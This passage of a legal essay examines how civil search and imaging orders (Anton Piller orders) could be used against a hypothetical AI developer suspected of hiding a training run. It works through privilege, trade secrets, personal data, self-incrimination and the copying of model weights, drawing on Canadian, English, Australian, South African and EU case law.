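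A mistake of this kind does not automatically disqualify a client's lawyers. If the two firms had been able to identify what they read, it might have turned out to be trivial, such as a letter enclosing a draft contract that later became public. A court also considers how the lawyers got the documents, what they did once they realised the documents might be privileged, how far the lawsuit has progressed and whether barriers inside the firm could prevent misuse. Celanese's lawsuit had barely begun, and the Supreme Court removed Cassels Brock as its lawyers and barred Celanese from consulting Kasowitz about Canadian litigation arising from the dispute.

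Some courts have imposed other penalties for badly conducted searches. York University's *Anton Piller Orders and Privileged Documents* mentions a 2005 Alberta case in which the judge awarded $35,000 for trespass and $10,000 in punitive damages. It also reports that an Ontario court soon applied the *Celanese* burden in a case that involved no search order.

A court could not remove a regulator from its own investigation of Larkfield, but it could order the regulator to hand the case to staff who had not seen the privileged documents, and it could exclude any evidence that came from reading them. Binnie's reasoning on the burden would also apply, since only the regulator would know what its officials had read. If the regulator had sorted the files with an AI model running on another company's computers, it might not know even that. If that company competed with Larkfield, the regulator should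 have to explain what the competitor's systems had kept.

### Three protections and a set of guidelines

Binnie wrote that anyone facing a search order should be protected by a carefully drawn order, a vigilant court-appointed supervising solicitor who is independent of the parties, and self-restraint by the searchers. The order should identify the material to be seized and set out how to deal with privileged documents. In *Celanese* all three protections fell short, and the failures were connected. If the order had explained how to handle a sealed envelope, the Cassels Brock lawyer would not have needed to telephone Eastman about it.

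He then gave guidelines for preparing and carrying out an order, for judges to use until legislatures or law societies produced model orders. The Law Society of British Columbia responded with the draft mentioned earlier. Australia already had standard terms, and the February 2025 version of the Federal Court of Australia's *Search Orders Practice Note (GPN-SRCH)* includes an example order that judges can adapt.

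| | Canadian guidelines | British Columbia draft | Australian practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the search starts | Normal business hours | 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on a business day | After service, normally between 9 a.m. and 2 p.m. on a business day |
| Time for legal advice | A reasonable time before entry | Up to two hours, or longer if the solicitor agrees | Up to two hours, or longer if the solicitor agrees |
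| Applicant's own staff | No specific rule | May join the search | Normally excluded |
| Report to the court | By a deadline the court sets | Within seven business days of a party's request | At or before the next hearing |
| Review of the search | The judge may require it within, for example, 14 days | If someone affected applies | At a hearing on a date fixed in the order |

### The first two hours at Larkfield

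Suppose a supervising solicitor arrives at Larkfield's office. Under the Canadian guidelines, the solicitor or the applicant's lawyer should hand over the order, the claim and the sworn evidence behind it, and explain the order in plain language to the defendant or a responsible employee. The British Columbia draft refers to whoever appears to be in control of the premises, which at Larkfield might be an office manager with no access to the computer systems. An order for an AI developer should therefore also name the job of someone who can control the storage accounts.

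Handing over the evidence could also expose the engineer. The Australian example order lets the court hold back confidential exhibits, so an official could swear the main affidavit and attach the engineer's statement as a confidential exhibit. But Larkfield could not easily argue that the engineer had a grudge without knowing who the engineer was. One compromise would be to show the statement to Larkfield's outside lawyers on condition that they did not identify the engineer to their client.

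Larkfield must then have time to call a lawyer. Binnie quoted the English practice of 2005, which allowed a defendant up to two hours, or longer if the supervising solicitor agreed, before admitting anyone else. In that time the defendant could collect documents it believed were privileged and hand them to the solicitor, who would set aside any that might be. Lawyers supporting Canadian Bearings argued that two hours was too short. Binnie left the period to the judge in each case but warned that unnecessary delay could "open the door to mischief".

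Two hours is also long enough to do a lot of damage where computer records are concerned. Larkfield could send the weights of a trillion-parameter model abroad four times in that period, on the connection assumed earlier. The period is still worth keeping because a company needs advice before it decides whether to refuse entry, but somebody has to protect the files while the company gets that advice.

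The British Columbia draft handles this better than the Australian example. Under both, the defendant must preserve the evidence from the moment of service. But in British Columbia the solicitor can appoint assistants, enter with them immediately and take reasonable steps to prevent destruction. One assistant could be a computer specialist, who would watch Larkfield's administrator block all deletions from the relevant accounts and switch off automatic expiry. The specialist wouldn't need to open any files. Under the Australian example, only the supervising solicitor may enter during the first two hours, so the computer expert would have to wait outside.

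Even a quick freeze might come too late if the receptionist telephoned a manager as soon as the solicitor walked in. The order should therefore require Larkfield to block deletions within a few minutes of service, before anyone discusses at length what the order means. The British Columbia draft forbids altering or erasing evidence remotely as well as on the premises, and it binds anyone who learns of the order, so it would cover an engineer working from home. It also requires people at the office to make reasonable efforts to get passwords from absent colleagues.

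Larkfield's staff may want to ask the solicitor what they should do. The solicitor can explain the order but is not their lawyer, and may tell the court what they say. In New South Wales, Australia, the Law Society's *Search Orders Guidelines for the Independent Solicitor* (2018) is stricter and requires the solicitor's report to include anything incriminating that staff say.

### Keeping the applicant out

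The Canadian guidelines call for the order to name the searchers or limit their number, and for the defendant or a responsible employee to be present. They do not address whether the applicant may take part. The British Columbia draft has a blank for the number of the plaintiff's representatives who may join the search party.

South Africa's courts do not allow an applicant or its own attorney to be part of the search party. The Supreme Court of Appeal held this in *Memory Institute SA CC t/a SA Memory Institute v Hansen and Others* (2003). A business had fallen out with two partners who wanted to leave and start a similar business. It obtained an order for an official called the sheriff to take goods from them and hand them over. The sheriff went to the partners' home with a member of the business and its attorney, and they took what they wanted. The court began its judgment by complaining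 that the name of Anton Piller, "once again, has been taken in vain". It also held that the sheriff must keep what is seized until a court decides what should happen to it.

Under a search order from the Federal Court of Australia, the applicant and its staff normally stay away from the search, but one or more of the applicant's lawyers must attend. The lawyers answer questions about whether the order covers a particular item, and promise not to tell their client what they learn unless the court permits it.

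The case for the South African rule would be strong if the applicant were a competing developer. A competitor's engineer might need only a few minutes with Larkfield's code to remember a useful training method, and no court could make the engineer forget it. The danger with a regulator is that its officials will notice evidence of something else and start a new inquiry. The South African rule would keep both the officials and their lawyer outside, leaving the supervising solicitor to decide alone which of thousands of files the order covered.

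The Australian arrangement would suit Larkfield better. The regulator's lawyer could attend to answer questions about the order, while its investigators waited by a telephone. The engineer who reported Larkfield should not come either, but could write down beforehand where the test results were. In an emergency, for example if the search showed that somebody was using the model to attack a hospital, the solicitor should be able to ring the judge and get permission to tell the regulator.

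Limiting who can take part in the search achieves little if the order covers too much. In *Viziya Corporation v Collaborit Holdings (Pty) Ltd & others* (2018), a case about electronic searches, South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal emphasised that an order must be specific about what the searchers may look for. At an AI developer, "all documents about evaluations" could cover much of the staff's work. A better description would be the answers and scores from tests of the finished model's hacking ability, run between stated dates and held in the storage account that the engineer identified.

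### The list, the report and the return to court

Before anything leaves the building, the supervising solicitor should give the defendant a detailed list to check. If that isn't practicable, the Canadian guidelines say the solicitor should keep the material, and the defendant's lawyers should have a reasonable chance to claim privilege before the applicant gets it. The British Columbia draft also lets the solicitor dispense with the list, but any report to the court must explain why.

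One person taking ten seconds per document could have listed the 1,400 documents in *Celanese* in less than four hours. If Larkfield's tests had produced two million answers, listing them at that rate would take 231 days without a break. A solicitor could easily call that impracticable and leave Larkfield with no record of what the searchers had taken. But a computer can list two million files in minutes, giving each file's size, date and a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. The order should require such a list, and Larkfield's staff could check a sample before the searchers left.

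The material then stays with the solicitor. In British Columbia this can include computers that the searchers couldn't examine on the spot, which the solicitor can hold for up to seven days unless the parties or the court extend the time. A note to the draft warns that taking servers away may shut down a business and lead to a claim for damages. Keeping copied weights safe raises further problems because a single leaked copy could be enough to run the model.

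The solicitor reports to the judge on how the search went. The Law Society of NSW wants the report to include who was present, what people said when the solicitor served the order, which rooms the search team searched and when, every phone call and email, and the defendant's attitude. For Larkfield, the list of rooms would matter less than a list of the accounts the team opened and what it did in each.

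Binnie suggested that a judge might require the applicant to bring the search back to court within a set time, such as 14 days, so that the court would review it even if the defendant did not ask. The British Columbia draft omits this step. Anyone affected can apply to change or cancel the order on two hours' notice, but the solicitor has to write a report only if someone asks for one. Larkfield's lawyers would certainly ask, but its employees and customers might not know that the searchers had copied their messages, so the automatic review is worth having for them.

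### How a lawyer can supervise a database query

The solicitors who searched Piller's agents were looking for drawings and papers, and anyone watching could see which ones they took. At Larkfield, a searcher would type a query telling a database which records to return. Suppose the searcher queries the database for all hacking-test scores from last winter and gets nothing. The scores might never have existed, staff might have moved them, or the searcher's account might not have permission to see them. A lawyer watching the screen would not know which. The lawyer might also not notice if the searcher left out the dates and copied every test the company had ever run.

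Under the Australian example order, only an independent computer expert may search a computer. The expert may copy the hard drive and search the copy on the premises or elsewhere, but must give the supervising solicitor the copies and a written account of the work before the next hearing. The Law Society of NSW advises solicitors to refuse to supervise a search if the applicant will not arrange for a forensic IT specialist to attend.

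The solicitor could still ask the expert to explain each query at Larkfield in ordinary language before running it, and compare the explanation with the order. Larkfield's technician could point out if the query was too broad or would slow the service for customers. The expert should use a read-only account, and the solicitor should keep a recording of every command. The EU's rules for model evaluations don't require an independent record of this kind.

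A solicitor who sees something going wrong also needs to be able to stop it. The Law Society of NSW says the solicitor has no specific power to halt a search and can only recommend that the applicant's lawyers suspend it and return to court. The example order partly makes up for this, since the computer expert and the applicant's lawyer promise to use their best endeavours to follow the solicitor's directions. At Larkfield, though, a bad command could damage a checkpoint before the parties agreed whether to stop. The order should let both the solicitor and the expert stop the work immediately.

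A recent Australian search shows how much data the experts may have to handle. In May 2024 the mining company Fortescue obtained orders against a technology company, Element Zero, and former Fortescue employees. Element Zero said it had developed its technology independently. The searchers took four terabytes of material from its offices and two homes, according to AAP's *Fortescue lands major court win against ex employees*. Two trained models of the size discussed earlier would take up the same amount of storage.

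The Federal Court of Australia told the computer expert not to give the digital copy to any party without the court's permission. The expert had until 30 May to deliver copies of the devices and online accounts to the supervising solicitor, who had one more day to take them to the court. According to *Submissions 14 August 2024* (2024), filed in the case, the respondents' lawyers also received copies. A copy would be useful to Larkfield too, because its own experts could check whether the searchers had missed evidence in its favour.

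Seventeen months after the search, Fortescue still could not inspect the seized material itself. Markovic (2025), in *Fortescue Limited v Element Zero Pty Limited (No 3)*, refused it access because both sides had already done extensive discovery, including searches of that material, and there was too little reason to think relevant documents were still missing. This is what Binnie meant by preserving evidence rather than rushing to use it. But a regulator that feared an attack with Larkfield's model could not wait seventeen months to test it. A statute should provide for a hearing within days on whether an expert may run the copied model.

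### Finding an independent expert

A forensic specialist who copies hard drives can easily be independent of both sides in a dispute about iron ore. It may be harder to find an independent expert who can tell which stage of training each of Larkfield's checkpoints came from. Most people with that skill probably learned it at a developer, so they may have worked for Larkfield or one of its competitors, own shares in one of them, or hope to be hired by one.

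The Australian example requires the computer expert to be independent of the applicant and the applicant's lawyers. It doesn't require independence from the defendant, presumably because a defendant who knows nothing of the search can't choose the expert. This rule would miss the more worrying connections in a search of Larkfield. An expert who wanted a job at Larkfield might overlook an awkward file, and one who worked for a competitor might learn too much.

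The European Commission has a broader rule for the outside experts who evaluate models on its behalf. Article 3 of its 2026 regulation requires it to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the provider under evaluation or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare any interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

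None of these considerations automatically disqualifies anyone, which is sensible because a strict ban might leave nobody qualified. The result therefore depends on how the Commission uses this flexibility. Suppose one candidate left Larkfield two years ago but still owns shares, while another runs a university laboratory that sold testing work to a competitor last spring. The Commission would have to consider the laboratory's contract. The former employee's job ended too long ago to fall within the minimum period, but the shares should appear in the declaration of interests and are probably the bigger problem.

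Under the regulation, outside lawyers and technical advisers who see confidential documents in the Commission's file on a provider's behalf must tell the Commission if they join that provider, or another company in the same market, within three years of the investigation. Article 3 contains no similar duty for the evaluators. A job offer from Larkfield a month after a favourable report would look bad even if the report was honest, so a search order should make the expert promise to disclose such offers, and perhaps to refuse them for a year or two.

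A provider can object to an expert with "reasoned observations", but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. A provider would seldom know enough about an expert's finances to prove this. In *Celanese*, Binnie put the burden on the people who had the information. The same reasoning suggests that the expert should have to answer a plausible objection with evidence.

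Asking Larkfield whether it objected to an expert before a surprise search would also reveal that a search was coming. Article 4 allows the Commission to keep a standing list of experts, and a court could do something similar. Developers could object to names on the list once a year, and a judge could then choose secretly from the remaining names. The same list could include supervising solicitors. In Australia the applicant proposes the solicitor and the applicant's lawyer pays the bill, which is tolerable when the applicant is a company that may never need another search. A regulator would apply for searches regularly, and a solicitor who stopped one might worry about not being chosen again.

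The court could also divide the technical work. A forensic specialist could use the engineer's notes to find an account, copy it and record each command. These are ordinary forensic tasks, so the specialist would not need to have worked for an AI company. Someone who understands model training could examine the copies later, in front of the supervising solicitor and an expert chosen by Larkfield. Larkfield would know about the search by then, so it could object to the examiner before any examination began.

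## Privilege, trade secrets, personal data and self-incrimination

Suppose the order against Larkfield covers messages about the two training projects, and the computer expert finds a 40-message Signal group chat on a manager's own phone. In it, the manager, two engineers and a lawyer on Larkfield's staff discuss last winter's training run. One engineer asks whether Larkfield has to report the run, and the lawyer gives an opinion. The other engineer explains how a change in method saved two weeks when the second project resumed from the first one's last checkpoint, and mentions missing a meeting for chemotherapy. Near the end, the manager admits telling staff to log the projects separately.

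Different rules protect different parts of this chat. Legal privilege keeps the lawyer's opinion from Larkfield's opponents altogether. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, mostly by limiting who may read it and why. Privacy and data protection law covers the engineer's illness and requires searchers to collect no more information about people than they need. The privilege against self-incrimination, which is separate from legal privilege, lets people refuse to give answers or material that could expose them to prosecution. An order that treated the whole chat as "confidential" would therefore withhold too much or too little, because a regulator may read a trade secret but usually not a lawyer's advice.

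### When a lawyer joins the conversation

English law recognises two kinds of legal privilege. Legal advice privilege covers confidential communications between lawyer and client whose dominant purpose is to give or get legal advice. Litigation privilege also covers communications with other people, such as an outside testing company, if the dominant purpose of the communication is to conduct a lawsuit that has begun or that the client reasonably expects. Neither protects the underlying facts. Larkfield could withhold its lawyer's opinion on the reporting rule, but it could not make the number of processor-hours privileged by telling the lawyer about it.

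At an AI developer, legal advice easily gets mixed into technical work. A lawyer may comment on a safety report that engineers are editing, or read a staff channel all day and answer one question in it. In a 2020 case involving the airline Jet2, the English Court of Appeal said that an email sent to both lawyers and colleagues is privileged only if its dominant purpose is to get or give legal advice. A safety review meant to decide whether a model is ready for release would usually not be privileged, although a lawyer's comments on it might be.

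American courts have had similar trouble. Best Law Firms' *General Counsel Warn Apple Ruling Threatens Attorney-Client Privilege* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers criticised Apple for using privilege aggressively to keep internal documents from Epic Games, which was suing Apple over its app store. Groups of company lawyers supported Apple's appeal, saying she had removed protection from documents that covered both legal and business matters. Judging each message separately avoids much of this problem, but it takes far longer than accepting or rejecting a privilege claim for a whole thread.

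Privilege also does not cover advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime or fraud. If the manager had asked the lawyer how to split the run so that the regulator wouldn't notice, Larkfield would probably lose the protection. But whether two projects count as one is an ordinary legal question. A judge should decide which question the manager asked, because searchers who read the messages to find out would see advice that may be privileged.

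### Filtering copied messages

In England, a new model order came into use in April 2025. Bates Wells' *Search and imaging orders* explains that the supervising solicitor must tell the searched party about both privileges, and that the applicant may not inspect the copies without the court's permission. The New Law Journal reports a lawyer's criticism that the order does not specifically address privilege when an expert copies a whole email account, although in a search the solicitor can review documents and exclude privileged ones. The limit on inspection makes this gap less serious, but somebody still has to remove the privileged messages before the applicant sees the rest.

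Sorting usually begins with search terms. Larkfield's lawyers would list the names and addresses of everyone who advises the company, along with phrases such as "legal advice". The expert would search the copy for these terms and set aside every match. Reviewers with no part in the investigation would then read the matches and mark the ones that were not privileged. Larkfield could object before the investigators received those documents, and a judge would settle any dispute.

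Suppose the copy holds 100,000 messages, of which 500 are privileged. If the search terms match 90 per cent of the privileged messages and 8 per cent of the others, the reviewers have 8,410 messages to read, and 50 privileged ones go to the investigators unreviewed. Signal chats are especially easy to miss because they may identify the lawyer only by first name, without an email address or a firm's standard footer. Larkfield's lawyers should therefore get a few days to check the unmatched messages too. Investigators who find legal advice should stop reading and return it, which the lawyers in *Celanese* failed to do.

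The reviewers should not work for the regulator. In 2019 a US federal appeals court stopped a team of government lawyers from filtering a Baltimore law firm's emails, partly because deciding what is privileged is a judge's job. The court ordering the inspection could appoint the reviewers instead, or have the supervising solicitor do the review.

### Narrower protection in EU investigations

During a raid in 2003, European Commission inspectors copied two emails between a manager at a subsidiary of Akzo Nobel, a chemicals company, and a lawyer on Akzo's staff. The lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar and had professional duties of independence. The Court of Justice of the EU held in 2010 that the emails were not privileged, because a lawyer employed by the client is not independent enough. According to Mayer Brown's *What's Happening in Competition Dawn Raids Across Europe?* (2026), a document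 is privileged under *Akzo* only if it relates to the client's rights of defence and involves an outside lawyer.

The pending *Broadcom* case concerns how far this rule reaches. In February 2026 the Commission asked the US technology company Broadcom for documents about how it licenses the software of VMware, which it bought in 2023. The request covered legal advice that was privileged in the United States. The Commission later agreed, exceptionally, to leave out advice from outside lawyers at that stage, but it still wanted communications with in-house lawyers. Broadcom asked the EU's General Court to suspend that part of the request.

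The General Court refused on 3 August. According to Macfarlanes' *Broadcom/VMware*, it held that the confidentiality of legal advice is an autonomous concept of EU law, because EU law would not be uniform if other countries' rules decided what was protected. It also found that Broadcom had not shown that documents handed over under compulsion would lose their protection in America. *Broadcom takes fight over protecting US legal advice to top EU court* (Crofts, 2026) reported that the company had appealed. The General Court has yet to decide whether the request itself was lawful, and the Law Gazette reports that an international association of company lawyers has asked to take part in that case.

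It is also uncertain whether privilege covers advice from independent lawyers qualified only outside the EU. In *General Court*, Linklaters sees coherent arguments on both sides, because these lawyers are independent but an earlier judgment referred to lawyers entitled to practise in a member state. Some national laws are moving away from *Akzo*. The French Parliament recently extended confidentiality to advice from in-house lawyers, though Mayer Brown reports that France's competition authority may resist applying the change.

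If the Commission applied the same rule under the AI Act, it could read the opinion in Larkfield's chat, which English, Canadian and American law would probably protect. The Commission might then send a British regulator a message that the regulator could not have read itself. Any agreement to share evidence should require the sender to filter it under the stricter country's rule first.

### The limited-use clause

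Trade secrets need a different procedure because a court often can't decide a case without seeing them. The message about the training method, for example, contains a technique a competitor would want, but it also shows that the second project continued the first, which the regulator has to prove.

Binnie's guidelines in *Celanese* call for a limited-use clause, under which the searching party may use what it seizes only for the pending litigation. If the bank that bought access to Larkfield's model obtained the search, it could use the message to support its claim but not to negotiate a lower price for its next contract. The clause also stops the searching party from giving the material to a newspaper or using it to start a second lawsuit, unless the court agrees.

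The clause would protect Larkfield much less if the applicant were a competing developer, because its engineers could not forget the method. If their next model used something similar, Larkfield would struggle to prove that they had not thought of it themselves. Courts therefore often let only named lawyers and experts see the most sensitive material. In January 2026 the UPC Court of Appeal (2026), which hears patent appeals for a group of EU countries, held that the financial penalty for breaching such a restriction falls on the party and not on its lawyer personally. The court may still exclude the lawyer from the case.

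A public inspector has little use for the method because it does not sell models, but its staff may later work for companies that do. A regulator might also have to show its file to a customer who complained. Larkfield should therefore be able to mark trade secrets before anything leaves the regulator, but not to withhold them from the investigators. The statute would also have to list the permitted uses, because a regulator might have no "pending litigation" when it searches.

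### Vivendi, Lagardère and the personal phone

In June 2023 the European Commission approved Vivendi's purchase of Lagardère, another French media group. It then began investigating whether Vivendi had taken control too early, and in September sent both companies binding requests for documents from 15 named people, spanning nearly four years. The requests covered personal phones and accounts those people had used for work even once, and any deleted files the companies could still recover. Vivendi said it had to apply about 100 search terms. Lagardère said its search terms would turn up more than 77,000 documents, many of them irrelevant.

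Clifford Chance's *EU General Court upholds European Commission's sweeping demand for messages* (2026) explains that if a conversation contained one keyword, the Commission's request covered every message in it from the relevant period. Investigators need the surrounding messages because a reply such as "yes, do that" can't be understood without them. But under the same rule, one mention of Larkfield's training project would also bring in any messages about the engineer's chemotherapy in the same conversation.

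Under the Commission's procedure, the companies would separate and encrypt documents containing sensitive personal data, and a few officials would examine them in a virtual data room, a secure online space with restricted access. Only documents that proved relevant would enter the case file. Journalists at Vivendi and Lagardère could also remove anything that identified their sources. The data room came from an earlier dispute with Meta. One request in that dispute involved 2,500 search terms and more than a million documents, according to vLex's *EU General Court Rules On Protection Of Private Data In Competition Investigations*.

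On 3 June 2026 the General Court upheld both requests. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Competition* (2026), a press release on the two judgments, says that the requests were likely to interfere seriously with private life but that the interference was justified. The General Court reasoned that the requests were limited to certain people, a set period and precise search terms, and that private information would be collected only incidentally. It also thought that companies could defeat an investigation if they were allowed to withhold work documents stored on personal devices. Vivendi has announced an appeal, and Mayer Brown reports that both rulings are under appeal.

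The companies received these requests in writing and had time to argue. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *How to defeat a RFI* (2024), the Commission offered the data room and the protection for journalists in a letter of 6 December 2023, more than two months after the original requests. White & Case's *Personal devices, WhatsApp and Signal within reach* notes that the Commission already copies personal phones during competition raids, and predicts that the judgments will embolden it. Nobody can negotiate safeguards while an expert is copying a phone, so an order for a surprise search should include them from the start.

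The Commission's definition of sensitive data is also narrow. It covers health, religion, politics, ethnic origin, sex life and a few similar matters, so it would include the chemotherapy but not an engineer's debts or a quarrel with a teenage son. A search order could instead protect anything private that was irrelevant to the case.

### Customers' conversations

The General Court's reasoning does not easily extend to users' conversations with Larkfield's models. Vivendi's executives were named individuals whose work was under investigation, and the Commission would collect their private information only incidentally. When a user asks a chatbot about a divorce, the whole conversation is often private information.

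An inspector would have more reason to look at conversations if customers were suspected of using the model to break into computer networks. Suppose Larkfield holds 50 million conversations and a list of hacking terms matches 1 per cent of them. At a minute each, one person would need about 8,300 hours, or four working years, to read the 500,000 matches. Many would come from students and security staff. Reading a random sample of 1,000 matches would be enough to estimate the share that involved real attacks to within about three percentage points, and would expose far fewer people.

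The expert could draw that sample on Larkfield's own system and remove account names before anyone read it. Removing them would not make the conversations fully anonymous, because people type their names, employers and illnesses into the text. The same is true of the logs that OpenAI had to give the news publishers. Reviewers should read the sample in a data room and take away only counts and the few conversations that matter. The rule about whole threads should not apply, since a person may ask about a computer password and a medical test result in the same conversation.

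### The video pirates who would not answer

In the House of Lords case *Rank Film Distributors Ltd v Video Information Centre* (1981), film companies had strong evidence that Michael Lee and Susan Gomberg were selling pirated video tapes on a very large scale, including to Kuwait. The companies obtained an Anton Piller order requiring the pair to let searchers in to look for films and take them away, to answer questions about their suppliers and customers, and to produce their business documents.

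The Law Lords held that the privilege against self-incrimination did not apply to the search and the removal of films. But it did allow Lee and Gomberg to refuse to answer the questions or produce the documents, because complying might expose them to a charge of conspiracy to defraud. Lord Wilberforce reached this result reluctantly and called it a "strange paradox" that the more criminal the defendants' activities appeared, the less the civil courts could do about them. He would probably have ignored the risk of prosecution for a minor copyright offence, which carried a maximum fine of £50 for a first conviction.

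Parliament reversed the result for intellectual property cases the same year, as EIP's *Exceptions to the privilege of self-incrimination* recounts. Under section 72 of what is now the Senior Courts Act 1981, defendants in these cases must answer, but prosecutors generally can't use the answers against them for a related offence. In *Phillips v Mulcaire* (2012), the UK Supreme Court applied the exception to a private detective who had intercepted voicemail messages for a newspaper, because the messages contained commercial information.

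The privilege survives outside such exceptions. *Power of courts to make orders for preserving evidence, etc* (1997), section 7 of the Civil Procedure Act, preserves in subsection (7) a person's right to refuse to do anything that might expose them or their spouse to "proceedings for an offence or for the recovery of a penalty". The word "penalty" matters for Larkfield because breaking a reporting rule may lead to a fine without any prosecution. The intellectual property exception would not apply, since failing to report a training run does not infringe anyone's copyright or trade secrets. If the bank sued over the false scores, a similar exception in the Fraud Act 2006 might apply.

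Another solution is for prosecutors to promise not to use the answers. In *A T and T Istel Ltd v Tully*, a 1992 case about an alleged fraud on a health authority, the House of Lords held that the privilege applies only while the threat of prosecution continues. A regulator that urgently needed to know where a dangerous model was could ask prosecutors for such a promise before the search.

Canada mainly restricts how incriminating answers can be used. A witness in a Canadian court generally has to answer an incriminating question, but the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms prevents prosecutors from using the answer to incriminate that witness in later proceedings, except in a prosecution for perjury or for giving contradictory evidence. Courts may also exclude other evidence that prosecutors could not have found without the answer. This protection may not cover someone who answers a searcher's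 question in an office, so a Canadian order should provide it expressly. Companies have no such protection in Canada or the United States, but in England they can claim the privilege against self-incrimination.

### From a civil search to a fine or a prosecution

The message about the logs is much easier to use later than an answer that Larkfield's manager gave during the search, because nobody forced the manager to write it. In *C plc v P*, an English court granted a search order in October 2005. According to the first judgment, P's solicitor said before the search that P would claim the privilege against self-incrimination for anything the search disclosed. Experts copied several computers, and indecent images of children were found. In *C Plc v P and Attorney General Intervening*, the Court of Appeal held in 2007 that the privilege did not cover "real" and "independent" evidence, as opposed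 to testimony that P had been compelled to give, so the images could go to the police.

The European Court of Human Rights made a similar distinction in *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996). Government inspectors had used legal powers to question Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, and prosecutors used his answers at his trial. The court held that using the answers this way was unfair, but said that the right to silence does not cover documents seized under a warrant. A password is harder to classify because it exists before the search, but giving it up may show that a person controlled the phone.

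A limited-use clause still stops the applicant from passing the chat to anyone else without the court's permission, which English judges have sometimes given. Maitland Chambers' *Process Development Ltd v Hogg (1995)* describes an employer that had recovered its own documents from an employee. The court released the employer from its promise of confidentiality so that it could give the documents to the police. But an applicant may not plan this from the beginning. In *Cobra Golf Inc and Another v Rata and Others*, a judge held in 1996 that a search order was wrong because the applicant had used it to get information for a later prosecution.

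In *Juman v Doucette* (2008), parents were suing a Vancouver childcare worker over their child's brain injury while the police investigated. The worker had to answer questions in the civil case, and the Supreme Court of Canada held that the parties could not give her answers to the police without a judge's permission, unless there was an immediate and serious danger. The police could still apply for a warrant. The same rule seems right for Larkfield. If the bank found the chat, it should be able to tell a judge that the chat appeared to show an unreported training run, and the judge could decide whether the regulator should have it.

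If the regulator itself carried out the search, a statute could let it use existing records to impose a fine without a second application, but prosecution should be treated differently. In *R. v. Jarvis* (2002), a tax case, the Supreme Court of Canada held that officials must stop using their compulsory audit powers once their predominant purpose is to establish criminal liability, though they may generally still use what they have already collected. A regulator that began to think of charging Larkfield's manager would likewise need to stop compelling answers and hand the case to investigators with ordinary criminal powers.

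### Who may read each message

| Part of the chat | British regulator | European Commission | The bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's opinion | No | Probably, because the lawyer works for Larkfield | No |
| Training method | Yes | Yes | Only that the second project continued the first |
| Chemotherapy | No | Only a few officials, to check that it is irrelevant | No |
| Manager's admission | Depends on why the manager wrote it | Yes | Depends on why the manager wrote it |

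The court-appointed reviewers should look for legal advice first, because people can't forget it once they have read it. In the same pass, they can remove personal data, such as a mention of someone's chemotherapy. Trade secrets, such as a training method, can stay in the chat log until the regulator wants to show the log to outsiders.

The manager's admission is the hardest message to deal with. If the manager was telling the lawyer what had happened in order to get advice, English and Canadian law would protect the message, and the regulator would have to prove the same fact from the logs or a witness. If the manager was reminding the engineers to keep the projects separate, the lawyer's presence in the chat would not make the message privileged. The reviewers would have to read the surrounding messages to tell which it was. If they still weren't sure, they should give the chat to a judge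 before the investigators saw any of it.

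## Model weights and logs as evidence that can be copied

The expert would have taken only a copy of Larkfield's chat, so the original would still be on the manager's phone while the reviewers worked through the copy. Judges designed the search order for objects that searchers could take away, list and later return. According to the Court of Appeal, Mr Justice Scott said in the *Columbia Picture* case that searchers should record everything in detail before removing it, copy what they needed and return the originals fairly quickly.

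Copying a computer file preserves the evidence while the owner goes on using the original. Larkfield could delete its logs the next day and the expert would still have them. This is much less disruptive than seizing paper files, which deprives the owner of them, but copying the weights would not stop Larkfield from running the model.

England's current standard form, the Ministry of Justice's *Model for a Search and Imaging Order* (2025), requires a list of the items that the applicant's solicitors remove, but not of the files that the computer expert copies. Even with a complete list of file names, Larkfield's lawyers might not know which version of a model the expert had copied. Developers usually split a large model's weights into many files whose names differ only by a number, and nobody can tell the version by looking inside them.

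Returning the evidence is the hardest part to adapt. A company that gets its papers back is roughly where it was before, apart from what the searchers remember. Giving back a copied file achieves almost nothing, because Larkfield already has the original and can't tell how many other copies exist. It needs to know that the searchers have destroyed their copies, and nobody can prove that completely.

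### Copy first, read later

According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, searchers under the older English form of search order were expected to read documents on the screen and copy the relevant ones individually. Once computers held hundreds of thousands of documents, copying everything became more practical. An imaging order requires a party to let an expert do this. It preserves the evidence quickly, but the expert inevitably copies private, privileged and irrelevant material as well.

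In *A v B* (2019), Mr Justice Mann had to decide who should search such copies first. He explained that searchers have to look through paper documents to find the ones that need preserving. Once an expert has copied a computer, however, its documents are preserved whether or not anyone reads them. An applicant who wants to search the copy must therefore justify the search separately, under the ordinary rules on showing documents to an opponent.

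Mann accepted that there could be good reasons to let an applicant search the copy. A defendant who might destroy evidence may not search for it honestly, although using outside solicitors reduces that risk, and an applicant may urgently need to trace property or find other wrongdoers. But the copy may contain a competitor's own secrets, which the applicant would normally have no right to see. Mann let the applicants in both cases before him search the copies, but only after the defendants' solicitors had had a chance to remove privileged documents. The applicants also had to tell the defendants which keywords they would use.

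The next year the Court of Appeal decided *TBD (Owen Holland) v Simons* (2020). Experts had copied about 400,000 documents during the 2018 search, and in February 2019 solicitors for the applicant, TBD, had the experts search the copies without the defendants' agreement or a court order. The keywords included the names of TBD's customers, suppliers and past and present employees, and they matched 146,108 documents, more than a third of the total. The experts tried to filter out privileged documents, but the filter failed, and a witness for the defendants later found 165 that he described as clearly privileged. The solicitors stopped acting for TBD. A judge halted the lawsuit and ordered TBD to pay an independent firm to sort the documents.

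Lord Justice Arnold used the case to set out rules for imaging orders. A judge should consider an imaging order before a traditional search order and, if granting one, should presume that a traditional search is unnecessary. The expert should normally keep the copies unread until a hearing with both sides. After that, the defendant should ordinarily search them and hand over the relevant documents. If the court lets the applicant search instead, the parties must agree on the method or the court must approve it.

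England introduced a model imaging order in 2022 and replaced it with the combined model in April 2025. The expert now makes two copies and holds them for the court. Bates Wells notes that an imaging order may require slightly less proof than a search order. In 2018 a judge asked whether he had "a high degree of assurance" that the applicant would win, and in 2024 another judge approved the distinction between the two orders. A lower standard could help a regulator whose evidence against Larkfield was just short of an extremely strong case.

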